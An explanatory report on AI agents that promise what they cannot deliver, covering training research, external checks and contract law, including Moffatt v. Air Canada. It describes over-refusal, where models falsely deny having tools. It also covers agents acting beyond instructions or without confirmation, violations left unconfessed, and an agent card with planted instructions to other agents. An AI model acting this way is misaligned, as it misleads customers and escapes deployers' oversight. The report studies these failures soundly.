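*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains models with a reward of this general kind, in which a wrong answer scores −1 and a refusal scores 0. But a model that almost never refuses produces almost no refusals to reward. The researchers therefore take failed attempts, keep the reasoning and replace each wrong answer with a refusal that explains what the model tried. They train on both versions, so the model learns that stopping at that point would have scored higher. If an agent promised a refund it couldn't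 issue, a developer could likewise replace the promise with an honest reply and train on both versions of the conversation.

Training can still fail to reward agents for recognizing what they can't do. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to cope with failing tools. An agent earns up to 1 point for completing a task and up to 0.3 for taking some of the required actions, but nothing extra for correctly giving up on a task that can't be done. The paper cautions that its results don't show that reward alone can teach an agent to abstain.

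### Rewarding an honest report

A penalty for false promises works only when the grader catches them. In December 2025, OpenAI described confession training, which tries to get the model to report its own failures. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed each one. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore loses no reward by admitting it and gets a better score for the confession.

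OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and ran tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of runs. This is a percentage of all runs, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to admit is higher.

Suppose the shop's agent drafts a reply promising a customer a refund tonight, then writes in its confession that it has no refund tool. The customer will still get the false promise unless a person or program reads the confession before the reply is sent. Confessions also can't reveal what the agent doesn't know. An agent that wrongly believes it can issue refunds will honestly report that it did nothing wrong.

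Because of this limit, confessions can help tell the two diagnoses apart. If an agent promises a refund and admits a moment later that it can't issue one, a lack of self-knowledge probably doesn't explain the promise.

Developers also train models on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A small experiment shows how such training can fall short. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) gave Qwen3-4B five written rules for office work, then trained it on examples of agents following those rules. Two of the rules were to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action and to ask when required information is missing.

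Before training, the model took 94 irreversible steps without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and training eliminated nearly all of them. Kovalenko and Redchych also tested the model in a simulated online shop with the same rules but unfamiliar tools. It paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 7 times in 547 tasks before training and 24 to 37 times afterwards, depending on the training data. They conclude that the model had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. An agent could learn a rule about promises just as narrowly.

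### Practice with impossible requests

Perhaps the simplest approach is to train agents on requests that can't be met. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to look up places and do calculations with tools. In some test tasks, a necessary tool failed permanently and no other tool could replace it. The model correctly refused 12.2% of these tasks before training. After training only on examples of successfully completed tasks, it refused 0.2%, and it usually treated the error message as if it were a result.

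A version trained by reinforcement learning failed differently. It often identified the error but made up an answer anyway, in one case after writing "It seems the tool is not available". Lv and colleagues blame rewards designed as if every problem had a solution. This fits the view that agents say yes to please, because the agent already had the relevant fact.

The researchers then altered 30% of the examples in the first kind of training. Some of the altered examples ended in a fatal error followed by a refusal. The refusal rate rose from 0.2% to 99.6%, and the model also did better on other changed tasks, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. Examples of recovering from an error raised the rate only to 1.7% on their own, so the model had to see examples of stopping.

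Most impossible promises don't produce visible errors like these, though. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes replies that rely on an ability the agent lacks even though the agent never calls a tool. When a support agent with no refund tool promises a refund, no call fails and no error message appears, so the agent has to notice that its list of tools doesn't include one for refunds.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) found an easy way to make impossible tasks. They ran several models on a solvable task, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 altered tasks and confirmed that about 94% were impossible.

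Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. On customer service tasks for shops and airlines, GPT-5.5's rate was 35.5%, and several other models went ahead more than 90% of the time. So an agent that correctly answers "Can you issue refunds?" may still fail to see that a longer request depends on a refund, because it must also work out which tools the request needs. Cheng and colleagues did not train any models on their 1,036 impossible tasks, but pairing each one with its feasible original would make suitable training data.

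### Too much caution

Kovalenko and Redchych found that refusals in training data can easily teach a model to deny having tools that it does have. In their first attempt, they trained Qwen3-4B partly on public collections of tool-use conversations, about 780 of which contained stock phrases about not having access to tools. The model's accuracy on a standard test of tool use fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, and in 255 of those cases it claimed not to have the tool it had just been given. False refusals like these also mislead users, for example when an agent wrongly tells a customer that the shop can't issue refunds.

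Removing the stock refusals restored accuracy to 84.8%, but the model became worse at declining when none of its tools fitted the request. The researchers then removed the necessary tool from 10% of their own training tasks and taught the model to name what was missing. This helped with some requests. For example, the model replied less often to emails that did not exist. But in the simulated shop, the model completed fewer tasks and made more purchases, cancellations and refunds without confirmation. The same training had a more extreme effect on Falcon3-3B, a smaller model, which went from about six tool calls per shop task to almost none.

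A different set of examples offered the model tools that were related to the request but couldn't fulfil it, as when an agent can look up a payment but not refund it. With these examples, the model again declined such requests as well as it had originally. But in the simulated shop, it took 64 irreversible steps without asking, compared with 24 before. Learning when a tool fits seems to have made the model less likely to check with the customer before using it.

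Kovalenko and Redchych also tried training the model away from specific mistakes, including claiming to have made a change it had not made. This worked no better than more training on good examples. If the result applies to promises, developers should train agents on examples of what to write instead of a false promise, not only penalise false promises.

Developers can train an agent on pairs of nearly identical requests, only one of which it can fulfil, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests models on such pairs. The best of 17 models handled both requests correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should, so developers probably can't count on general progress to solve the problem.

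### Learning to read the scaffold

An agent's abilities depend on its scaffold, so a model that learns in training that it can't issue refunds will be wrong when a shop gives it a refund tool. The model needs to learn to check which tools it has before it tells a customer what it can do.

One way to teach agents to promise only what they can do is to vary the scaffold during training. *ASTRA* (2026) mixes irrelevant tools into an agent's list during reinforcement learning, so that the agent must learn which to ignore. Agents trained with only the tools they needed did worst. The results also suggest that the irrelevant tools should range from obviously useless to nearly suitable.

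Developers could train agents on limits of authority in the same way. The same customer could ask for a £180 refund in two training conversations, one where the shop's refund limit is £50 and one where it is £200. The agent would be rewarded for promising the refund only when the limit is £200. None of these studies does this, and these limits are harder to learn than missing tools because the payment system may not enforce them.

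The information also has to reach the model in a form that it will use. Kovalenko and Redchych's first trained models were not told which tools had irreversible effects. When the researchers added this to the tool descriptions and renamed some tools, unconfirmed steps in the simulated shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could have been chance. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) finds that the wording of a search tool's refusal strongly affects whether an agent gives up. A deployer may therefore get more honest replies from "No refund tool is connected" than from an empty result.

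Training what an agent says may not change what it does, either. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests whether models that learn to refuse harmful requests in text also stop carrying them out through tool calls. In three models, such calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, but other runs were inconclusive, and the paper concludes that this training does not reliably control tool use. An agent trained to write "I can't refund more than £50" might still send £180, and training it not to send that much might not stop it from promising to.

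### What to say instead of a flat promise

Refusing is honest, but other honest replies are often more useful. The table shows four replies that training could aim for in the heater case, along with the closest thing researchers have tested.

| Reply | Example | Closest training test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal that names the gap | "I can't issue refunds in this chat." | Office tasks with a tool removed |
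| Forecast with a probability | "There's about an 80% chance it will arrive by Thursday." | Confidence in answers to questions |
| Offer to ask someone | "I'll ask the manager whether we can refund £180." | Requests for missing information |
| Conditional commitment | "If the warehouse confirms a heater by noon, I'll book a courier for Thursday." | None in these studies |

A forecast lets customers decide for themselves whether to stay home, provided that about eight in ten customers who hear "80%" get their heaters on time. Damani and colleagues' reward could train agents to make forecasts this reliable, but they tested it only on questions and maths problems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that exact probabilities can sound unnatural and that a speaker can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

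The most relevant test concerns an agent's offer to ask someone. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of a set of software and database tasks. The agents could get the details by asking a simulated human. The models tested completed 75% to 89% of the tasks when given all the details, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the problem, writing in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

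Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, an open model. The model gained 0.3 points for each useful question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a one-in-four chance of being useful. The model also earned a final reward for the share of missing details it had found. It learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that what it learned was not specific to one kind of task.

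The evaluation used only 30 new tasks of each kind, and the simulated human always answered at once. A shop manager may take a day to approve a refund, by which time the agent may no longer be running. The agent in the evaluation also had to ask for missing facts rather than for permission. But the skill is close to what the shop's agent needs, which is to notice when it can't settle something itself and ask the right person. An offer to ask the manager is itself a promise, so the agent must have a way to reach the manager. Meta's support agent offered to escalate a case when it had no way to do so.

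A conditional commitment is useful when the agent can do its part but depends on someone else. Wei and colleagues' agents often dropped promises of this kind, so training would have to reward the agent for acting when the warehouse confirms the heater, as well as for stating the condition. In a chat window with no scheduler, the agent can't follow up on its own, so it should ask the customer to write again after noon.

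## The view that commitments should pass checks outside the model

A shop's refund limit is stored in its settings and its stock levels in a database. An agent can look both up, so there is little reason to train a model to guess them. On this view, the scaffold should block any commitment that the shop's records don't support, regardless of the model's estimate of its own abilities. Bank software similarly blocks a withdrawal larger than the balance, even when the teller is honest.

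The main advantage of a check outside the model is that it works whether an agent misjudges its abilities or agrees just to please the user. If a shop hasn't given its agent a refund tool, comparing the draft reply with the list of tools will catch a promised refund in either case. The deployer can also read the rule, test it, and change it the day the refund limit changes, without retraining the model.

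A check helps most when it fails on different cases from the model. Suppose a model drafts an impossible promise in 50 of every 1,000 replies. If the check misses one in ten of these, 5 reach customers. A check that shared the model's mistakes might miss six in ten, and 30 would reach customers. This is a reason to check promises against a database rather than rely on a second model's opinion. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether repairs would succeed, the models usually agreed and were usually wrong together.

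### Looking things up in Project Vend

The second phase of Project Vend is the closest thing to a field trial of this view. In the first phase, Claudius tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date immediately. After Anthropic made it research both first, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes and says it rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organization has learned from earlier mistakes.

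Other changes replaced Claudius's guesses and memory with records. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, so Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss. Payment links let it collect payment before placing an order, so a customer could no longer request something expensive and then refuse to pay. Claudius could also set itself reminders. As the phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

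Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools together, so it isn't clear which change caused the improvement. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have had to test the old model with the new procedures and the new model with the old ones.

The research step was also only partly outside the model. The prices came from suppliers' websites, but the step depended on Claudius following the instruction to look at them. The limit on purchases was firmer because Claudius had no access to a payment interface.

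### Who does the checking

Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, was supposed to be a check on Claudius too. The number of items given away fell by half after Cash arrived, but Cash still approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots because it ran on the same model.

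A checker on the same model can still be useful. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested one in simulated airline customer service. The checker read the airline's policy and the whole conversation, then passed or blocked each tool call that would change something, such as a booking. If it blocked a call, it told the agent what was missing, such as the customer's confirmation. The checker raised the share of tasks that agents got right in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for a third model.

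The difference may come from the jobs the two were given. PolicyGuard's checker had a written policy and a narrow question to answer, such as whether the customer had confirmed a booking. Cash had sales targets and a general duty to approve spending, and it relied mostly on Claudius's account of what the customer wanted. It had to decide whether to be generous in a particular case, which is a harder question to answer well.

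People have been better at checking than Cash was. The $5 MacBook sale failed because only a person could complete the purchase. Andon Labs plans to keep requiring a person to complete high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such tricks.

This protected Andon Labs' money, but it would not have protected an honest customer, because the agent had already agreed to the sale by the time a person looked at it. If the shop checks only the purchase, it has to break any promise it can't afford, so the check needs to come before the agent makes the promise.

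### Checking before speaking

A deployer could put the steps in this order:

1. The agent drafts the commitment but does not send it.
2. The agent fills in a form with the action, the deadline, the resources it needs and its authority to promise them, along with any condition.
3. The scaffold checks each entry against a live system, such as the stock database or the courier's calendar.
4. If every entry passes, the scaffold reserves the resources and creates the scheduled jobs that will carry out the commitment or check on it.
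5. The agent sends the message.
6. If something goes wrong later, a scheduled job starts the agent, which warns the customer.

The form is close to Singh's notation for commitments, with entries for resources and authority added to catch commitments that the debtor can't keep.

Suppose the agent in the better-equipped heater shop drafts its usual sentence on Monday: "I will bring a new heater to your flat by 3 pm on Thursday and refund the old one." It contains two commitments, so the agent fills in two forms.

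| Entry | Delivery | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Bring one heater to the flat | Pay £180 to the customer's card |
| Condition | None | Old heater back at the warehouse |
| Deadline | Thursday, 3 pm | One day after the return |
| Resources | One heater, one courier slot | £180 in the refund account |
| Authority | May replace faulty goods | May refund up to £200 |
| Scheduled job | Check the courier booking on Thursday at 9 am | Pay when the warehouse records the return |

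The delivery form fails on its first entry because the agent has no tool for delivering anything. It can book couriers, so it changes the action to booking one. The stock database shows two heaters, but the courier's only free slot on Thursday is from 2 to 5 pm, so the form fails again on the deadline. The agent changes the deadline too. Every entry now passes, so the scaffold reserves a heater, books the slot and schedules both jobs. The agent writes, "A courier will bring your new heater between 2 and 5 pm on Thursday. We will refund £180 within a day of getting the old one back."

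If the courier booking fails after the scaffold has reserved the heater, the scaffold has to release the heater, or the shop will gradually build up reserved stock that nobody can buy.

On Thursday at 9 am, the scheduled job finds that the courier has cancelled. The agent runs through the steps again, finds a slot on Friday and tells the customer. The shop has still broken its promise, but the customer can now borrow a heater for the night instead of waiting at home until five. The following week, the warehouse records the return and the refund goes out.

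If a shop lets its agent refund at most £50, a form for a larger refund would fail the check on the agent's authority. The agent could then offer to ask the manager.

The procedure works less well where there is no live system to consult. Andon Labs' agent could not have checked a database to find out whether its gym proposal would be ready in two hours, because that depended on the agent's own work. The best available evidence would be its record on similar jobs.

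Researchers have already built parts of this, though mainly to control agents' actions rather than their statements. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the rules of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into Datalog, a language for logical rules, and has a separate program block tool calls that break them, such as calls made without consent or for ineligible requests. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out that checking one action at a time doesn't guide an agent through a procedure with several steps. Their system turns the policy into a map of the whole procedure. At each customer turn, it identifies which requests are still open and gives the agent its next step.

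### What another company's agent can do

If the courier has its own agent, the shop's agent needs to find out what that agent can do. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a standard for this. Google released it in April 2025, and it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file listing its name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in.

Some of a card's contents are precise. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes the card's list of technical features as "a promise, not a wish list". For example, if the list doesn't include notifications of changes in a task's status, the agent must answer any request for them with a specific error.

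The skills are defined much more loosely, although they matter more to a customer. Each has a name, description, tags and examples, but Ghumare notes that A2A doesn't define what they mean. If the courier's card lists "same-day delivery", the shop's agent has to judge whether this includes carrying a heavy heater up four flights of stairs.

A card also describes what an agent can do in general, so the shop's agent still has to ask about Thursday by sending the courier's agent a task. The courier's agent can start work, reject the task, ask for more information or pause until someone authorizes the next step. Under A2A's rules, the pause does not count as permission, so an agent that asks for approval of a £180 refund can't treat its request as approval.

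The courier can sign its card cryptographically. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the courier has any vans. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read them and judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included a statement to other agents that its product "should be the top recommendation" for certain uses. The reviewers judged only the text, so nobody knows how many of the other 282 agents can do what their cards list.

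Someone has to test agents to find out whether they can do what they claim. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) lists standard tests, trials in an isolated environment and endorsements from other agents as ways to verify a declared ability. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes storing the results as tamper-resistant receipts, so that other agents don't have to take the claim on trust. A receipt would help the shop choose a courier. But an agent that passed its test in October may have lost a tool since then, so the shop should still get a confirmed booking before it promises anything.

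### Proof that a user approved a payment

Customers also use agents to shop, and a merchant needs to know whether such an agent is allowed to spend its user's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed records called mandates. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a Payment Mandate proves to the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for that basket. The merchant signs the basket first, and both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of it, so an agent can't get approval for one basket and buy another.

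If the user is present, they approve the final basket on a screen that no language model controls. If they will be away, they sign limits in advance, which AP2 calls an open mandate. The agent later fills a basket and signs the final, closed mandates itself, and the merchant and payment companies check that these fit the limits. AP2 requires ordinary program code for all such checks, even at a company that uses an AI agent for everything else, because it treats any agent as a potential attacker.

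A valid mandate can still lead to a purchase the user didn't want. Suppose a customer lets an agent buy "an electric heater for up to £180", and the agent picks a small fan heater that can't warm the flat. The purchase is within the limits and every signature is valid. One question in the introduction on AP2's website is how a merchant can be sure that a request reflects what the user truly wants. A mandate can show this only to the extent that the user wrote it down.

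*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using shop access that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop has a record of a valid login, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, but nothing connects the two records. A shop that required a Checkout Mandate should reject this order because the user never signed one, but an order placed through an ordinary saved login would not go through that check.

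AP2's records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves others to resolve it. As Luitel notes, it doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the records. AP2 also can't show that the goods will arrive. A shop could still use signed mandates for its own promises. If a manager signed a mandate for refunds of up to £200, the payment system could check each refund against it without relying on what the agent says it is allowed to do.

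### Paying when the agent fails

Some promises will fail even after every check has passed. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose handling these with tools that other industries use for unreliable contractors, such as deposits and insurance. They call their proposal the Agentic Risk Standard. Hua told Fortune that safety research reduces the chance of failure but that "probability is not a guarantee", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

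In their example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars by a deadline. The user's assistant and the agent providing the service sign an agreement that states the task, the deadline and how to judge success. The user's side locks the $2 service fee in escrow, where neither party can take it out alone. The agent also needs the $10 before anyone can judge its work, so a third party, the underwriter, insures that sum. Before the agent gets the $10, the underwriter charges the user $0.20 and makes the provider lock up $1 as collateral.

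Afterwards, an evaluator compares the bank's receipt with the agreement. If the exchange went through, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, the user gets the fee back and can claim the lost money from the underwriter, up to an agreed limit. The provider may also forfeit its collateral. Paying $2.20 to change $10 would not be worthwhile, but a larger sum would go through the same steps. A job that gives the agent no access to the user's money, such as writing a report, needs only the escrow.

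The standard can work with AP2. A mandate would show that the user authorized the job, and the agreement would determine where the money goes if the job fails.

Hua and colleagues tested the insurance in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter set its premium at

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of failure, *M* is the user's money at risk, *D* is the provider's collateral and *λ* is the underwriter's markup. (This *λ* has nothing to do with the earlier one for the cost of failure.) If £180 is at risk, the provider has put up £90 and the chance of failure is 10%, the premium is £9 with no markup and £18 with a markup of 100%.

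With no markup, users bought insurance for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter went broke. With a 100% markup, the underwriter stayed solvent, but users insured only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The loss figures leave out the premiums users paid, so the real savings were smaller.

In those runs the underwriter had access to each job's true risk. When the researchers made it miss all risk, it estimated *p* as zero and charged no premium. Users insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost far more than before. Hua and colleagues conclude that pricing the risk is the main bottleneck. Pricing the risk would be especially hard for promises to customers, because nobody has published how often agents keep them.

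Reimbursement also helps only with losses that money can repair and that the agreement covers. Someone left without heating in January would still be cold after a refund. But a provider that could lose its collateral has a good reason to check the courier's calendar before its agent promises delivery on Thursday.

### What checks cost

The program in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* can make about 24,000 decisions a second, so a check against written rules takes almost no time. Checks by people take longer. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and its staff once did not respond for a while, so customers asking for their money had to wait. After half an hour, the chief executive agent was writing about a "nuclear" payment crisis and creating many useless notes and tasks.

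The value of a check depends on how much a broken promise costs. In the earlier example, it cost the shop 20. If 5% of the agent's drafts contain impossible promises and a check catches them all, it saves an average of 1 per draft, so it is worth running only if it costs less than that. If a broken promise costs 100, the check is worth up to 5 per draft. A shop might therefore have a manager approve every large refund but use only a stock lookup to check a promise to deliver a spare part.

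Fixed rules are also less flexible than a sensible employee. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, warns that a layer without judgment will enforce a policy's mistakes. If someone enters the refund limit as £20 instead of £200, the check will block the heater refund, and the agent can't overrule it even if it notices the error. This is a reason to send blocked commitments to a person who can correct the rule, but a weak reason to let the agent decide, since someone could also talk the agent into overruling a correct limit.

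### Promises that bypass the form

The most serious weakness is that an agent can make a promise without filling in the form, simply by writing, "Don't worry, you'll have your money tonight." A program that monitors tool calls won't detect this promise, because the agent hasn't made a tool call.

A deployer can narrow this gap by having the scaffold insert dates and amounts from completed forms. The agent could still write the apology and the explanation, but the scaffold would hold back any message in which the agent had written a date or amount itself. This would catch "by 3 pm on Thursday" but not "very soon" or "we'll sort it out".

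For those, the deployer needs a second model to read outgoing messages. This model only has to spot a promise and look for a matching form. That is easier than the task Andon Labs gave its monitoring models, which often lacked the context to tell whether a statement was true. The second model will still miss some bad messages and flag some good ones. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had models screen the 310 agent cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad ones and wrongly flagged about 14 good ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the good ones, and a filter that held back half of a shop's harmless replies would be unusable.

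The shop can also give each completed form a reference number and tell customers that a promise counts only if it has one. Customers would need a way to look the number up on the shop's website, because an agent can invent one, as Meta's support agent did. Even then, a customer with a broken heater may never have read that rule, and will probably believe the agent when it says the money is coming tonight.

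## The view that the deployer should be bound by what its agent says

Suppose a shop's AI agent promises a customer a refund, and the money doesn't arrive on time. Under current law, an AI agent is not a party to any contract, so if anyone owes the customer a refund, it is a person or a company. The natural candidate is the shop, which put the agent to work and profits from it. On this view, the shop should be responsible for what its agent promised even if nobody on the staff knew about the promise.

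### Can an AI promise in its own name?

A promise gives the hearer a claim against the promiser. A customer who is promised a heater can demand it, complain if it doesn't come and expect compensation. Searle's conditions for promising also require intentions, which a language model may not have.

Even if models do have intentions, it is hard to see how the shop's agent could owe anyone anything. It has no money to pay compensation, and by Thursday it may have no record of the conversation. It is also unclear what exactly would owe the heater, since the same model may be talking to thousands of other customers, and the shop may replace it next week.

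A defender of AI promises can point out that companies make contracts even though they have no minds either. Companies can do this because the law lets them own property, sue and be sued. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems similar powers, including the power to make contracts. They are mainly concerned with future systems with their own goals. Such systems and humans might each fear that the other will attack first, and enforceable contracts would give both sides something to lose by fighting.

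That argument has little bearing on a shop's support agent today. If the refund were the agent's own debt, the customer could claim only against the agent's money, and a shop could avoid paying by keeping its agent's account empty. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin cites a similar worry from Mortimer, a Canadian commentator, that corporations would use AI systems with legal personality as scapegoats.

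### The rules on attribution

Attribution is the legal rule that determines who is treated as having acted when an automated system acts. The basic American rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote as a template for state laws long before chatbots could negotiate. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act calls a program that works without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe such a program as a tool with "no independent volition of its own".

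Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". The comments explain that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. For example, if a computer orders goods when stock reaches a set level, the order is attributed to the computer's owner, just as it would be if an authorized employee had typed it.

Section 14 adds that electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form one with a human customer. According to the comments, the intention to contract comes from the programming and use of the machine, which answers the objection that nobody at the company intended the contract.

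Under these sections, "We will refund £180 tonight" counts as the shop's own statement. The act leaves the question of whether it forms a contract to ordinary contract law. In American and English law, for example, a promise usually doesn't bind unless the other party gives something in return. The shop is therefore probably bound by its agent's promise to deliver a heater the customer has paid for, but may not be bound by the agent's promise of a free voucher to cheer up a customer.

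The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents make, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The company TinyFish points out that the statute doesn't explain what makes an action attributable. This matters when an agent exceeds its instructions. The stock computer in the 1999 comments orders goods within limits its owner set, but a shop that told its agent to refund no more than £50 could argue that a promise of £180 was not the shop's act.

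The 1999 comments were written on the assumption that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. But they said that AI might produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may enact. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attribution. If they haven't, an automated system's action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Attribution doesn't fail "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". The shop therefore couldn't disown the £180 promise just because it had never expected its agent to make one, although the law of mistake or the optional Article 8 might still release it.

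The official guide, UNCITRAL (2025), says that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" where they might suggest otherwise. The guide also separates attribution from liability. Attributing the promise to the shop is usually the first step, and other law then determines what the shop owes.

It can be harder to say who "uses" a system when one company runs it for someone else. The guide lists factors to consider, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. In Matt Robb's keyboard sale, Meta ran Muse and controlled most of how it worked, but Robb had put it to work for him and would have received the money. Under the Model Law, the promise to meet the buyer would probably be Robb's, even though he knew nothing about it. The guide says a user needn't know about each thing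 the system does. It also leaves users free to bring a claim against the system's provider.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law has more detailed rules for human agents, such as shop assistants. An assistant has actual authority to do what the shop has permitted, either explicitly or by implication from the job. An assistant has apparent authority when the shop's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the assistant may act for the shop.

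Suppose a shop puts an assistant behind the refund counter but privately limits the assistant to refunds of £50. If the assistant promises a customer £180, the assistant has no actual authority to do so. But the shop has put the assistant where customers expect to arrange refunds, and a customer with a faulty £180 heater has no reason to suspect a limit. The shop will probably have to pay. It would not be bound if the assistant offered to sell the building, because apparent authority has to come from something the shop did, and an assistant can't create it just by claiming to have it.

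If a human assistant makes a promise without actual or apparent authority, the customer can usually claim against the assistant personally, because someone who acts for another implicitly guarantees that they have permission to do so. When an AI agent makes such a promise, the customer can't recover the loss from the agent and must either find another ground for a claim against the deployer or bear the loss.

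Strictly speaking, the rules on authority don't cover AI agents, because agency law requires the agent to be a legal person. Gilbert + Tobin describes two proposals for getting around this. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", applying parts of agency law without treating the software as a person. Another scholar, Oliver, would treat the deployment itself as an open offer, as if the deployer had announced that it would deal on whatever terms its program stated. Under Oliver's approach, judges wouldn't have to decide what a program believed or intended.

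The theories give different answers when the agent promises £180 and its hidden limit is £50.

| Theory | Whose promise is it? | Does the shop owe the £180? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a tool | The shop's own | Yes, unless other law releases it |
| The agent is a constructive agent | The shop's, through its agent | Yes, if the customer could reasonably believe the agent had authority |
| Deployment is an open offer | The shop's, on the agent's terms | Yes |
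| The agent is a party itself | The agent's | No, the agent owes it |

Scholz's approach fits these cases best. Under it, the shop would have to honour a promise of an ordinary refund, but probably not Claudius's offer of a security job, because few people would expect a vending machine to hire staff. The open-offer approach is simpler but much harsher on deployers. Gilbert + Tobin asks whether people who use agents should have to give them a "blank cheque".

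### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false assurance is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

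Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt then paid $794.98 for the flight to Toronto and, a few days later, $845.38 for the flight home, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

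Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is often credited to the airline, for instance in a press report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), but it is Rivers's summary of the argument. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there.

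Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. This required Moffatt to show that the airline had a duty to take care, that it carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that the right answer was on another page of its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

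The tribunal calculated that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare, including taxes and charges. It awarded the difference of $650.88, which interest and tribunal fees brought to $812.02. (It put the total that Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36, but the two tickets add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 short.)

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. He did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract or that the airline had to keep the chatbot's promise. The difference could change the result of another case, because reasonable care is a defence to negligent misrepresentation but not usually to breach of contract. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won against a claim like this one.

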